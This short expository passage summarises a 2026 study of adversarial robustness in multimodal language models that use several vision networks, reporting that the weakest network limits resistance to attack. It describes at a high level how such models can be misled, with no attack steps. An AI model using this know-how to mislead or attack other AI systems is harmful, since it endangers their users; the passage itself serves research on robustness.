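Adding members can also give an attacker more to exploit. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models that process images through several vision networks. The weakest of those networks limited the models' resistance to attack, so adding a vulnerable network to a resistant one could make the whole system easier to mislead.
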